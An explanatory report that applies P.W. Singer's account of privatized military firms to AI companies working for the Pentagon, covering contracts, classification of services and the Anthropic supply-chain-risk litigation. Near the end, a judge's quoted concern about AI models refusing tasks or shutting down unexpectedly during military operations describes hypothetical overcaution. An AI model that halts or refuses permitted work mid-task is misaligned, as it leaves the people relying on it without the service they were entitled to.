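# P.W. Singer's privatized military industry as an analogy for AI firms in security

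## Singer's account of the privatized military industry

The privatized military industry consists of companies that sell military services for profit, from combat and training to intelligence and supply. It grew quickly in the 1990s and became widely known during the Iraq War, when more than 20,000 private contractors worked in the country. The American political scientist Peter Warren (P.W.) Singer wrote one of the first systematic accounts of it. Writers on law and security have recently begun to compare these contractors with companies that supply artificial intelligence to armed forces, such as Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop large language models. How good the comparison is depends largely on what kind of company Singer was describing.

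Singer first set out the argument at length in *Corporate Warriors* (2001), an article in the Winter 2001/02 issue of *International Security*. A book with the same main title followed in 2003 and won the American Political Science Association's prize for the best policy book of the year. The updated edition of *Corporate Warriors* (2008) has three parts, on the industry's rise, organization and implications, and adds a postscript. Singer wrote the article as a fellow at Harvard, then spent years at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to *Full Site Text* (2026), a plain-text copy of his website, he is now a strategist at New America, another think tank, and a professor at Arizona State University. He has also written books on child soldiers, military robots, cyberwar and social media, and has advised technology companies, including the drone maker Skydio.

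### What counts as a privatized military firm

Singer defines privatized military firms (PMFs) as "profit-driven organizations that trade in professional services intricately linked to warfare." He lists services including tactical combat, strategic planning, intelligence gathering and analysis, troop training and technical assistance. He avoided the more common term "private military company" because people mostly used it for firms that fight, and he thought firms that provide training or supplies belonged to the same industry and raised the same problems.

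Hiring soldiers is much older than the privatized military industry. Private contractors supplied most of the forces in the Thirty Years' War, and the Dutch and English East India companies commanded armies, negotiated treaties and minted their own money. Singer regards the state's monopoly on violence as the historical exception. By the twentieth century, norms against private armies had strengthened, and the trade had mostly shrunk to freelance ex-soldiers. Singer's model case is Les Affreux, "the Terrible Ones", who fought in the Congo in the 1960s. Such mercenaries formed ad hoc bands, worked for one client, sold only combat and wanted to be paid in cash.

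A PMF differs from a mercenary band in its corporate form. Many PMF employees had been mercenaries, but the firm that hires them is a registered business with a permanent hierarchy. It advertises, competes openly for contracts, can raise money by selling shares, and can serve several clients in several countries at once. Singer argues that this structure changes how the firm recruits, deals with clients, and affects a war. PMFs differ less from the East India companies, which also had shareholders and hierarchies, than from the Congo freelancers. But the East India companies used force mainly to protect their own commerce, whereas PMFs sell military skill to others.

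The word "services" in the definition matters as much as the word "firm". In *Corporate Warriors*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Singer (2005) said that the industry performs functions soldiers used to perform, rather than making weapons, tanks or aircraft carriers. In an undated abstract, also headed *Corporate Warriors*, he likens the change to the wider economy's move from manufacturing to services.

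The comparison with AI firms depends on whether they are selling something more like a good or a service. An army that buys a tank crews it with its own soldiers, but an army that buys a service continues to depend on the supplier's staff, judgement and willingness to stay. If an AI model is like the tank, its developer is like an arms maker, and much of Singer's analysis does not apply to it. The boundary between goods and services was not always clear, even in the 1990s. During its war with Eritrea, Ethiopia leased what amounted to a small air force from the Russian aircraft maker Sukhoi, including fighter jets, pilots and ground staff. Singer treats that deal as part of the privatized military industry, though Sukhoi mainly sold goods.

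### Why the industry grew

Singer gives three causes for the industry's rise. The most immediate was the end of the Cold War, which increased both the supply of soldiers for hire and the demand for them. Armies around the world shed more than six million personnel in the 1990s. Some elite units, such as South Africa's 32nd Reconnaissance Battalion, kept their structure and went into business. Surplus weapons, including fighter jets, went on sale. Weak governments lost their superpower patrons just as new internal wars broke out, and the great powers were reluctant to take casualties in places that no longer mattered to their rivalry. Singer quotes Timothy Spicer, an executive of the British firm Sandline, who described the business plan as "We fill the gap."

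The second cause was a change in warfare. Cheap small arms had spread so widely that almost any group could mount a serious threat; in 2005 Singer put the price of an AK-47 in Kenya at one goat. Expensive weapons, meanwhile, had become too complicated for the people the armed forces could retain. Singer said that a US Navy guided-missile destroyer in the Iraq War carried twenty contractors from six companies, who operated its air defence system.

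Singer's 2001 article comes closest to anticipating the present when it quotes a forecast that Thomas Adams published in the journal *Parameters* in 1999. Adams reported the US Army's conclusion that it would need contractors even close to the fighting to keep its most modern systems working, especially its information systems. He wrote that information warfare "may well become dominated by mercenaries." That word conflicts with the article's careful distinction between firms and mercenaries, and the prediction is mostly about staffing. Skilled computer specialists could earn far more outside the army, so the army would have to hire them on contract. Neither writer describes a technology that only private companies know how to build. Singer came closer to that idea in his 2005 talk, where he observed that the American military no longer developed its own technology, as it had with radar and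 the atomic bomb, but bought it off the shelf.

Both changes created demand, but governments could have met it by paying their specialists more or rebuilding their own units. Singer's third cause explains why they turned to the market instead. After Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the collapse of the Soviet economies, privatization had enormous prestige. Companies were outsourcing too, with worldwide spending projected to reach $1 trillion in 2001, double the figure of three years earlier. Governments had already contracted out prisons, schools and welfare programmes, and military work came next. Singer is describing a belief in the efficiency of markets, which could drive policy whether or not the savings appeared.

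Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, extend this third strand to AI. They trace the Pentagon's reliance on AI companies to a shift that began by the end of the 1970s and sped up over the next two decades. During that time the government handed technology development to industry and shed much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. They judge that the promised savings largely did not materialise, because defence companies merged when budgets fell after the Cold War, competition declined and costs stayed high. Their history is broader than Singer's, since it covers weapons manufacture as well as services, but it suggests that the way of thinking he identified outlasted the conditions of the 1990s.

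### The tip of the spear

Singer sorts privatized military firms (PMFs) by how close their work comes to combat. He borrows this idea from soldiers, who rank units by their distance from the "tip of the spear".

Military provider firms are the closest to the battlefield in Singer's typology. They fight, directly command units in the field, or both, and their typical client is a weak government facing an immediate threat. The classic example is Executive Outcomes, a South African company that offered the kind of work special forces do. It fought in Angola and Sierra Leone and, by Singer's account, stopped at least two coups in Sierra Leone in 1996. Both governments had little cash and allegedly paid their military firms by selling mineral or oil rights to related companies.

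Military consulting firms advise, train and reorganize armies. Singer compares them to management consultants such as McKinsey. MPRI, an American company, could call on more than 12,000 former officers, including four-star generals. After the war in Bosnia, a group of moderate Arab states wanted to strengthen the Bosnian government's army and counter Iran's influence over it. They paid MPRI to train the army instead of sending troops. Consulting work lasts longer than a provider's emergency contract and often pays better.

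Singer distinguishes consultants from providers by what he calls the "trigger finger" factor. A consultant may transform how an army fights, but the client's own soldiers do the fighting and bear the final risk on the battlefield. The test is less literal than its name suggests, because Singer's definition of a provider also covers direct command and control of units in the field, which does not require firing a weapon. He also names Airscan, a company that flew aerial reconnaissance, among the firms with battlefield capabilities. A company can therefore count as a provider because of what it observes or directs.

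Military support firms work furthest from the fighting. They handle logistics, transport and technical support, and take no part in planning or carrying out attacks. Many were large ordinary businesses before they took on military work. Brown & Root, a division of the American company Halliburton, specialized in big civilian construction projects before it found that military engineering was profitable. It supported US forces in Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda and Bosnia, and then won a $1 billion contract for Kosovo. An army that has handed over its supply and maintenance to such firms cannot operate for long without them.

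### The market and its consequences

On Singer's account, a privatized military firm (PMF) was cheap to start because it needed no factories or standing army. Most PMFs kept a database of qualified people and hired them contract by contract, much as the internet companies of the time avoided owning shops. Weapons were cheap and labour was plentiful, and firms could attract the best recruits by offering two to ten times a soldier's pay. Because entry was so easy, the number of firms had reached the high hundreds. But the industry had begun to consolidate, because a known brand and a record of past work helped firms win contracts. Armor Holdings had made twenty acquisitions in three years, and the defence company L-3 bought MPRI in 2000.

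Singer's best-known number is his estimate that the industry earned as much as $100 billion a year, which is best read as a sign that the business was large. He says the industry's secrecy prevents an exact count, and he based the estimate on two publications and correspondence with investment analysts. The segments he could measure were far smaller, at about $2 billion a year for private military training in the United States and $400 million for clearing mines. In 2005 he still put the figure at roughly $100 billion, although he had forecast strong growth and the Iraq War had since created the largest market the industry had ever known. According to a 2019 analysis from NDU Press, the publishing house of the US National Defense University, no one truly knows how much money the market for private force involves.

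Singer expected three groups of consequences for international security. The first is contractual, because the client wants security while the firm wants profit. This is a version of the principal-agent problem, in which the party that carries out a task has interests of its own. The second is market disruption, since anyone with money, including rebels and drug cartels, can turn it into military power within weeks, and rivals find it harder to judge one another's strength. The third concerns policy, since a government can use a firm to get around its legislature or public opinion, and hiring one can upset the government's relations with its own army. He offered all of these as hypotheses, most with some historical or anecdotal support, and tied each to particular types of firm. For instance, he associates the danger of a firm taking over its client with providers alone. In the 2005 talk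 he also listed gaps in the law as a separate dilemma.

### Singer and the comparison with AI firms

Singer does not appear to have applied the book to AI companies. The *Private Military Firms* page of his website lists fifteen selected articles on the subject, only one of them later than 2010. That article, Defense One's *Send private-security contractors into Gaza?* (2024), criticizes a proposal to send armed contractors into Gaza after a ceasefire and does not mention AI. In it, Singer returns to questions of cost, command, legal accountability and misaligned interests, and cites an official estimate that the United States lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and theft on contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

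*China is Turning to Private Firms for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Singer and Brazil, 2024) is probably the closest Singer has come to applying his account to AI firms. It treats Chinese hacking companies, one of which had just lost 577 internal documents to a leak, as a case of privatization in intelligence work. These technology firms sell a service to a state, but the service is hacking, not AI. Singer's writing on military AI focuses on concerns other than privatization. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he warns of arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machine-assisted weapons. He also notes that the civilian language models now entering military systems learned mostly from the open internet, which prepares them poorly for war. That criticism would apply even if the government had built the models itself.

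In *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, Mouratidi (2026) compares AI suppliers with both military contractors and conventional weapons makers, without invoking Singer. Military AI needs monitoring and retraining after delivery, so the supplier's staff work inside the armed forces. Mouratidi therefore concludes that buying military AI is closer to buying a service than a product. In an earlier example of this arrangement, IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military.

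In *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Yilma Makonnen argues that companies like Palantir represent a larger break with the past. Earlier debates about contractors often concerned delegated action, such as training troops or moving equipment. Makonnen says these companies raise the question of delegated perception, because their software helps decide what a commander sees and which threats look urgent. This is a good point, though the difference is partly one of degree. Singer's 2001 definition of a PMF already included intelligence gathering and analysis, and Airscan was already selling battlefield surveillance to armies.

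## What AI firms sell to the military, and where they fit in Singer's classification

Singer classified companies by the work they did, and AI companies now do several kinds of work for the armed forces. Two of the best known sold to security agencies from early on. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the investor Peter Thiel thought PayPal's fraud-detection software might also find terrorists, and Palantir grew out of that idea. Anduril began in 2017, sold surveillance towers for the US–Mexico border, and moved on to drones and munitions. Both are defense-technology firms, newer companies built largely around software and autonomy for military and security customers. The frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, started military work later, two of them after changing their own rules.

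### How the labs came to work for the Pentagon

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" from its usage policy, according to Hoijtink and van der Kist's *Platforms on the Frontline*. OpenAI then agreed to combine its models with Anduril's equipment for detecting and shooting down drones. In 2017, Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone and satellite footage. Google later pledged not to offer AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people, but reversed that pledge in 2025.

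In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending can be far lower. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these labs' models to reach classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir. According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), US forces used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela and to identify targets in the strikes on Iran the following month.

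The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on use, and on May 1, 2026, it signed up other suppliers for classified work. Reports differ on whether there were seven or eight because the morning's press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX now includes xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight and describes them as "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply much of the computing infrastructure on which other companies' models run.

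Palantir and Anduril have much larger agreements. The U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 Palantir contracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In March 2026, the U.S. Army (2026) combined more than 120 purchases from Anduril into one agreement worth up to $20 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the first order under the Anduril agreement was for $87 million. In October, Anduril announced another Army contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend a command-and-control system that runs on its Lattice software. Lawrence (2026) reported that only $162.8 million of that is for the base period.

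Revenue is a better guide to the size of these businesses. Toh and Ayoub put military contract revenue in fiscal year 2025 at $903 million for Palantir and $912 million for Anduril, against $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, the largest US military contractor. Palantir has grown quickly since. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that the company's revenue from the US government reached $953 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure also covers civilian agencies.

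### What the labs agreed to supply

Public announcements revealed little about what the labs were selling. The Intercept published more detail in September 2026, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. It had sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

All four labs agreed in July 2025 to provide their best language models and to build prototype tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, brief it on their current and likely future models, forecast the risks of those models, and join "tabletop exercises", which simulate real situations as a game. Google's contract included briefings on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". The labs, in turn, could receive test data, briefings on missions and threats, and Pentagon plans for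 future AI use, partly to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract added OpenAI engineers who will work inside the military to help government staff install and use the company's system. They may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare, and to "theatre components", which belong to a particular region.

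Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by The Intercept, describes engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. OpenAI replies that it supports legitimate national security work, including cyber defence, and that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The papers don't show how close the collaboration became in practice, because they list what the labs agreed to do and the government blacked out the items it added later. They do show that the labs were selling expert work along with software.

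### Sorting OpenAI's contract

Singer has not classified OpenAI. In the table below, this report applies his criteria to the public parts of the company's contract.

| What OpenAI agreed to supply | Nearest of Singer's types | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers to help install and use the system | Support | They give technical help and the client's staff do the military work |
| Comments on AI strategy, briefings, risk forecasts | Consulting | OpenAI advises and the Pentagon decides |
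| Tabletop exercises | Consulting | They resemble the training and planning help that MPRI sold |
| Access to its models | Support, at first sight | The client's staff operate the model |
| Prototype tools for "warfighting" and other uses | Unclear | The type depends on what the tool does |

Based on the released papers, OpenAI would not be an outright provider in Singer's classification, because none of its employees would fight or command troops. Most of the work in the contract resembles MPRI's, except that engineers would do it instead of retired generals.

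Model access is harder to classify than the table suggests. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, observes in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that much of the department's work is filling out forms and formatting talking points. A model used for these tasks is far from combat, but the same model, under the same contract, could also help an analyst choose what to bomb. Brown & Root knew whether it was building a camp or delivering fuel, but a model's developer may not know how the client uses its product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

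The engineers are hard to place for a different reason. Singer's spear has a single scale, closeness to combat, which combines what people do with where they do it. *The Evolving Private Military Sector* (Dew and Hudgens, 2008) separates the two, with one axis for the type of activity and another for whether it happens in a "hot" zone or at home. An OpenAI engineer who resets passwords at a regional headquarters does support work near the fighting, but a colleague in California who tunes a model for target analysis may have far more influence on a strike. It is unclear which of them is closer to the tip on Singer's scale.

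### Avant's refinement

Singer's categories were hard to apply even before AI. The American political scientist Deborah Avant found in 2005 that many military companies sold services from several parts of Singer's spear and moved between them as clients changed. Blackwater, for example, guarded officials, taught shooting, ran a parachute training team and made an armoured vehicle. Avant therefore classified contracts instead of firms. Dew and Hudgens list her five types as operational support, site and personal security, military advice and training, crime prevention and intelligence, and logistical support.

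Their own survey supports her. Of 395 firms whose activities they could trace, 53% offered protection, 76% advice or training, and 86% some form of support, so most firms must have offered more than one of these. The figures come largely from what the companies advertised, which may be more than they could do.

Avant's approach suits AI companies even better. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is a privatized military firm. But briefing the Pentagon on adversaries' use of AI is plainly a military service. Avant's method also lets an analyst treat Google's briefings, cloud storage and language model separately.

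The large Army agreements, however, make Avant's method harder to use. Anduril's agreement covers goods and services as needed, according to Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026), and the company's president, Matt Steckman, called it "an ordering guide". Such a contract could contain all five of her types, or none if the Army bought only missiles, so classifying Anduril's work requires looking at each order.

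Dew and Hudgens went further and classified capabilities, because a firm can often do work that nobody has yet hired it to do. A general-purpose model is an extreme case, because when the client signs the contract, even the developer has yet to discover much of what the model can do.

### Goods and services

Singer's definition excludes companies that sell only goods, and much of Anduril's business is selling goods. In July 2026 the Pentagon signed a framework agreement to expand production of Anduril's low-cost stand-off munitions (Singsit, 2026, *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW*). A company that makes such weapons is an arms manufacturer. The Air Force's new "drone wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones, are goods too. Anduril and General Atomics will build the first of them, while six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly,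 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Because the Air Force is buying the aircraft and the software separately, the aircraft can be classed as goods without deciding how to class the software.

Lattice and Palantir's platforms are closer to services. Palantir is known for its forward-deployed engineers, who install, adapt and run Palantir's software inside a customer's organisation. Hoijtink and van der Kist argue that these engineers serve the same purpose as Anduril's hardware, which they call a "Trojan horse" for its software, quoting an industry phrase. Both draw the military into a platform that is costly to leave later. Anduril answers that no single company should control the Army's whole command system, and that a common data layer lets the Army add other companies' products without rebuilding everything.

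Updates alone don't turn a product into a service, since tanks need spare parts and warships need new software. A better test is whether the product would still work if the supplier's staff stopped supporting it. A missile in storage would still fly, but a data platform would probably get steadily worse after a while as data sources changed and nobody adjusted it. Mouratidi's conclusion that military AI is closer to a service therefore fits Palantir's platforms and the labs' engineers much better than it fits Anduril's missiles. By this test, which goes beyond what Singer proposed, Anduril is an arms maker with a growing service business, rather like Sukhoi in Ethiopia.

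### The "trigger finger" when software chooses

Singer separated consultants from providers by who does the fighting. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines data from many sources and helps soldiers pick out potential targets. Soldiers still carry out any strikes, so Palantir is a consultant under a literal reading of Singer's test.

But MPRI trained officers who later made their own decisions in battle, whereas targeting software gives advice about a particular strike. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators, who are supposed to verify the targets it recommends independently, may defer to it too readily. If they do, the client's soldier still pulls the trigger, but the decision rests mostly on the output of the supplier's software. Singer also counted command as provider work. Software that directs attention and ranks targets comes close to command, but the fit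 is only partial because Palantir has no authority to order anyone to fire.

Autonomous weapons may strike without a person pulling the trigger. The Pentagon is investing in drones that can go on striking targets after they lose contact with their operators, and Anduril's drones use Lattice to identify and track targets. A soldier who lays a mine also leaves the last step to a device, and nobody calls the mine's manufacturer a mercenary. This comparison works if the army sets the limits and the weapon stays as delivered, but less well if the supplier keeps revising the software that recognises targets, because its staff then still influence what the weapon hits long after the sale.

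OpenAI's technology has come close to this line. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for systems that direct drone swarms on a commander's orders. One successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. The model wouldn't choose the target, and a human would still give the order, but a mistranslation could send the swarm to the wrong place. Singer's test, which concerns people, has no category for such an error.

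### A different kind of market

The companies Singer studied needed little money to start. Dew and Hudgens traced 550 of them, well over 90% privately held. Among the firms whose founders they could identify, about three quarters were started by former soldiers, half of them from special forces. The firms recruited from overlapping databases, so a client who lost one company might be able to hire some of the same people through another. Dew and Hudgens thought the sector would never become a major part of the military-industrial complex, because it lacked the economies of scale that had concentrated weapons manufacturing in a few companies.

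Frontier AI has economies of scale. Spending on AI is approaching $2 trillion over two years, according to S&P Global research that Gerut cites, and only a handful of companies can afford to train the leading models. Defense-technology firms need less capital, but investors often fund them long before customers do. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* describes Rebellion Defense, a software start-up that reached a $1 billion valuation on promises of a large government contract and then failed to win it. Jeans and Wang (2026) reported that Anduril was in talks in July 2026 to raise money at a valuation of about $100 billion.

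The frontier labs earn most of their revenue from businesses and consumers, while Anduril still sells mainly to governments. Palantir is shifting toward commercial customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its US commercial revenue of $984 million exceeded its US government revenue for the first time.

These differences weaken Singer's conclusion that military power is for sale to anyone with money. A drug cartel can't hire OpenAI's engineers or build a frontier lab. It could download an open model, but it would get no staff to adapt it. Singer's fear that a provider might take over its client also applies less, since these companies have no troops.

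Singer's point about armies' dependence on support firms is stronger when there are few suppliers. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, now considers it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and signing eight companies is a sensible response. But some of the eight sell models and others sell the infrastructure that models run on, so they can't all replace one another. Suppliers also depend on one another. Anthropic reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components.

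Singer's worry about diverging interests also applies more strongly to AI labs, because they advise the Pentagon on how to adopt products that they sell. The contracts justify this on the grounds that the labs know what the next models will be able to do, which outsiders mostly don't. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and wants independent assessments instead. The Army has gone further and made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve, where they help guide its AI strategy. The Army says the executives will have no part in its contracts with companies, but advice on strategy can still raise demand for a product.

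Civilian revenue also gives a firm more power in its dealings with the state. MPRI depended largely on government work and had to keep its clients content. A lab whose Pentagon contract is capped at $200 million can afford to lose it, and may have more to fear from its civilian customers and staff if it agrees to everything the Pentagon asks.

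## When the state depends on a private supplier: Singer's contract problems and the Anthropic dispute

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms and lost its military business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, which sounds much like the loss of control Singer warned of 25 years earlier. His warning was part of a longer argument about how contracts between states and military firms go wrong, and only some of that argument fits the Anthropic dispute.

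### How contracts with military firms go wrong

Singer starts from the principal-agent problem. The firm's staff make many of the decisions on which the state's security depends, and they may not choose as the state would. A client could correct those decisions if it saw everything the firm did, but Singer argues in *Corporate Warriors* that war makes firms unusually hard to supervise. Few clients have experience hiring them, contracts often have vague requirements, and the work happens abroad amid the confusion of fighting.

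A poorly supervised firm may cut corners. During the Balkans conflict, Brown & Root allegedly either failed to deliver on four of its seven contractual obligations or severely overcharged the US Army for them. A firm may also avoid risks or let a war drag on, because it earns more that way and keeps its equipment intact. Some observers suspected this of Ethiopia's hired Sukhoi pilots, who rarely engaged Eritrea's air force. Eritrea was rumoured to have hired Russian and Ukrainian pilots too.

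A client that relies on a firm for an essential service also risks losing that service when it most needs it. In 1994 Sierra Leone hired Gurkha Security Guards, a company made up mainly of Nepalese soldiers. After its commander died in a rebel ambush, the company broke its contract and its employees fled the country. The government then had no effective force until it could hire another firm. Strong states face this risk too, because a general can order soldiers, but not a contractor's mechanics, to stay at their posts. A firm may also stay and dominate its client. Singer reports a lasting suspicion that Executive Outcomes helped oust Sierra Leone's leader in 1996 in favour of a general its executives got on with better.

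Some clients tried to align the firm's interests with their own. Angola, Papua New Guinea and Sierra Leone allegedly did this by paying with mining and oil rights. A firm whose associates own a mine has to defend it, so its fortunes depend on the client's survival. A government could even sell rights to a mine that rebels held, and the firm then had to attack the rebels to collect its fee. Singer compares such deals to a Faustian bargain because the country permanently loses the resource to get through a short emergency.

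Defenders of the industry reply that a firm that deserts its client will struggle to find another. Singer answers that many contracts are closer to one-time deals than to continuing relationships. A firm in a collapsing state may care more about getting its people out than about future contracts, and no international law would punish it for leaving. His argument is convincing for small firms in places like Sierra Leone, but less so for Brown & Root, which the Army hired for one operation after another. But if the allegations against Brown & Root are true, repeat business didn't stop it from overcharging.

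### The dispute over "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy that barred some applications. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, and asked Anthropic to replace that policy with one allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen.

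On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it excludes the supplier's products from covered defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later noted that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

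Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to comply. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designations on March 3, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, wrote that the company had become "an unacceptable national security threat". On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

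### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. One case went to Lin's trial court in California, and the other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal purchasing more widely |
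| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do, besides sabotage | "subvert" a system | "manipulate" a product |
| Court | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld, 2–1, on September 25 |

In California, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

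In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, that the government had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and that officials had retaliated against it for criticising them. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, but ruled that it could not impose "sweeping penalties" on a critic.

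A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two rulings are therefore compatible in how they read the statutes.

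Accounts conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Katsas pointed out, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon had even given it a contract. The Pentagon took action only when the company refused the new term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause. The timing does suggest that the refusal prompted the action, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and told other companies to shun Anthropic. Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Officials were probably angry about both the refusal and the publicity.

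Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law and did not address the free-speech question. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should have a similar meaning, covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being deemed a national security threat itself. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors in general. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that Congress's statements about the law also count against the majority.

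Katsas has a point about motive, because software that refuses a task on principle leaves a soldier no better off than software that an enemy has sabotaged. But Henderson's objection is hard to answer, because many software companies limit how customers may use their products, and on the majority's reading an agency could treat almost any of them as a security risk for enforcing those limits.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the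 court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is suggestive but limited evidence.

### Could Anthropic have left the Pentagon in the lurch?

Singer does not appear to have written about the dispute, so comparing it with the contract problems he describes extends his work. The Pentagon's side of the case resembles Singer's warning about dependence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of "mission-critical" AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

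Michael told the courts, as an example, that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If an officer has to call a company during an attack, the state has lost some control. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

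The D.C. Circuit majority shared the worry. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic couldn't have caused this by shutting Claude down remotely. Lin found it undisputed that once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a model, the company can't access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. The usage policy was only a contractual promise, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Unlike the Gurkha guards, who could leave by plane, a copy of Claude installed on a classified network stays there.

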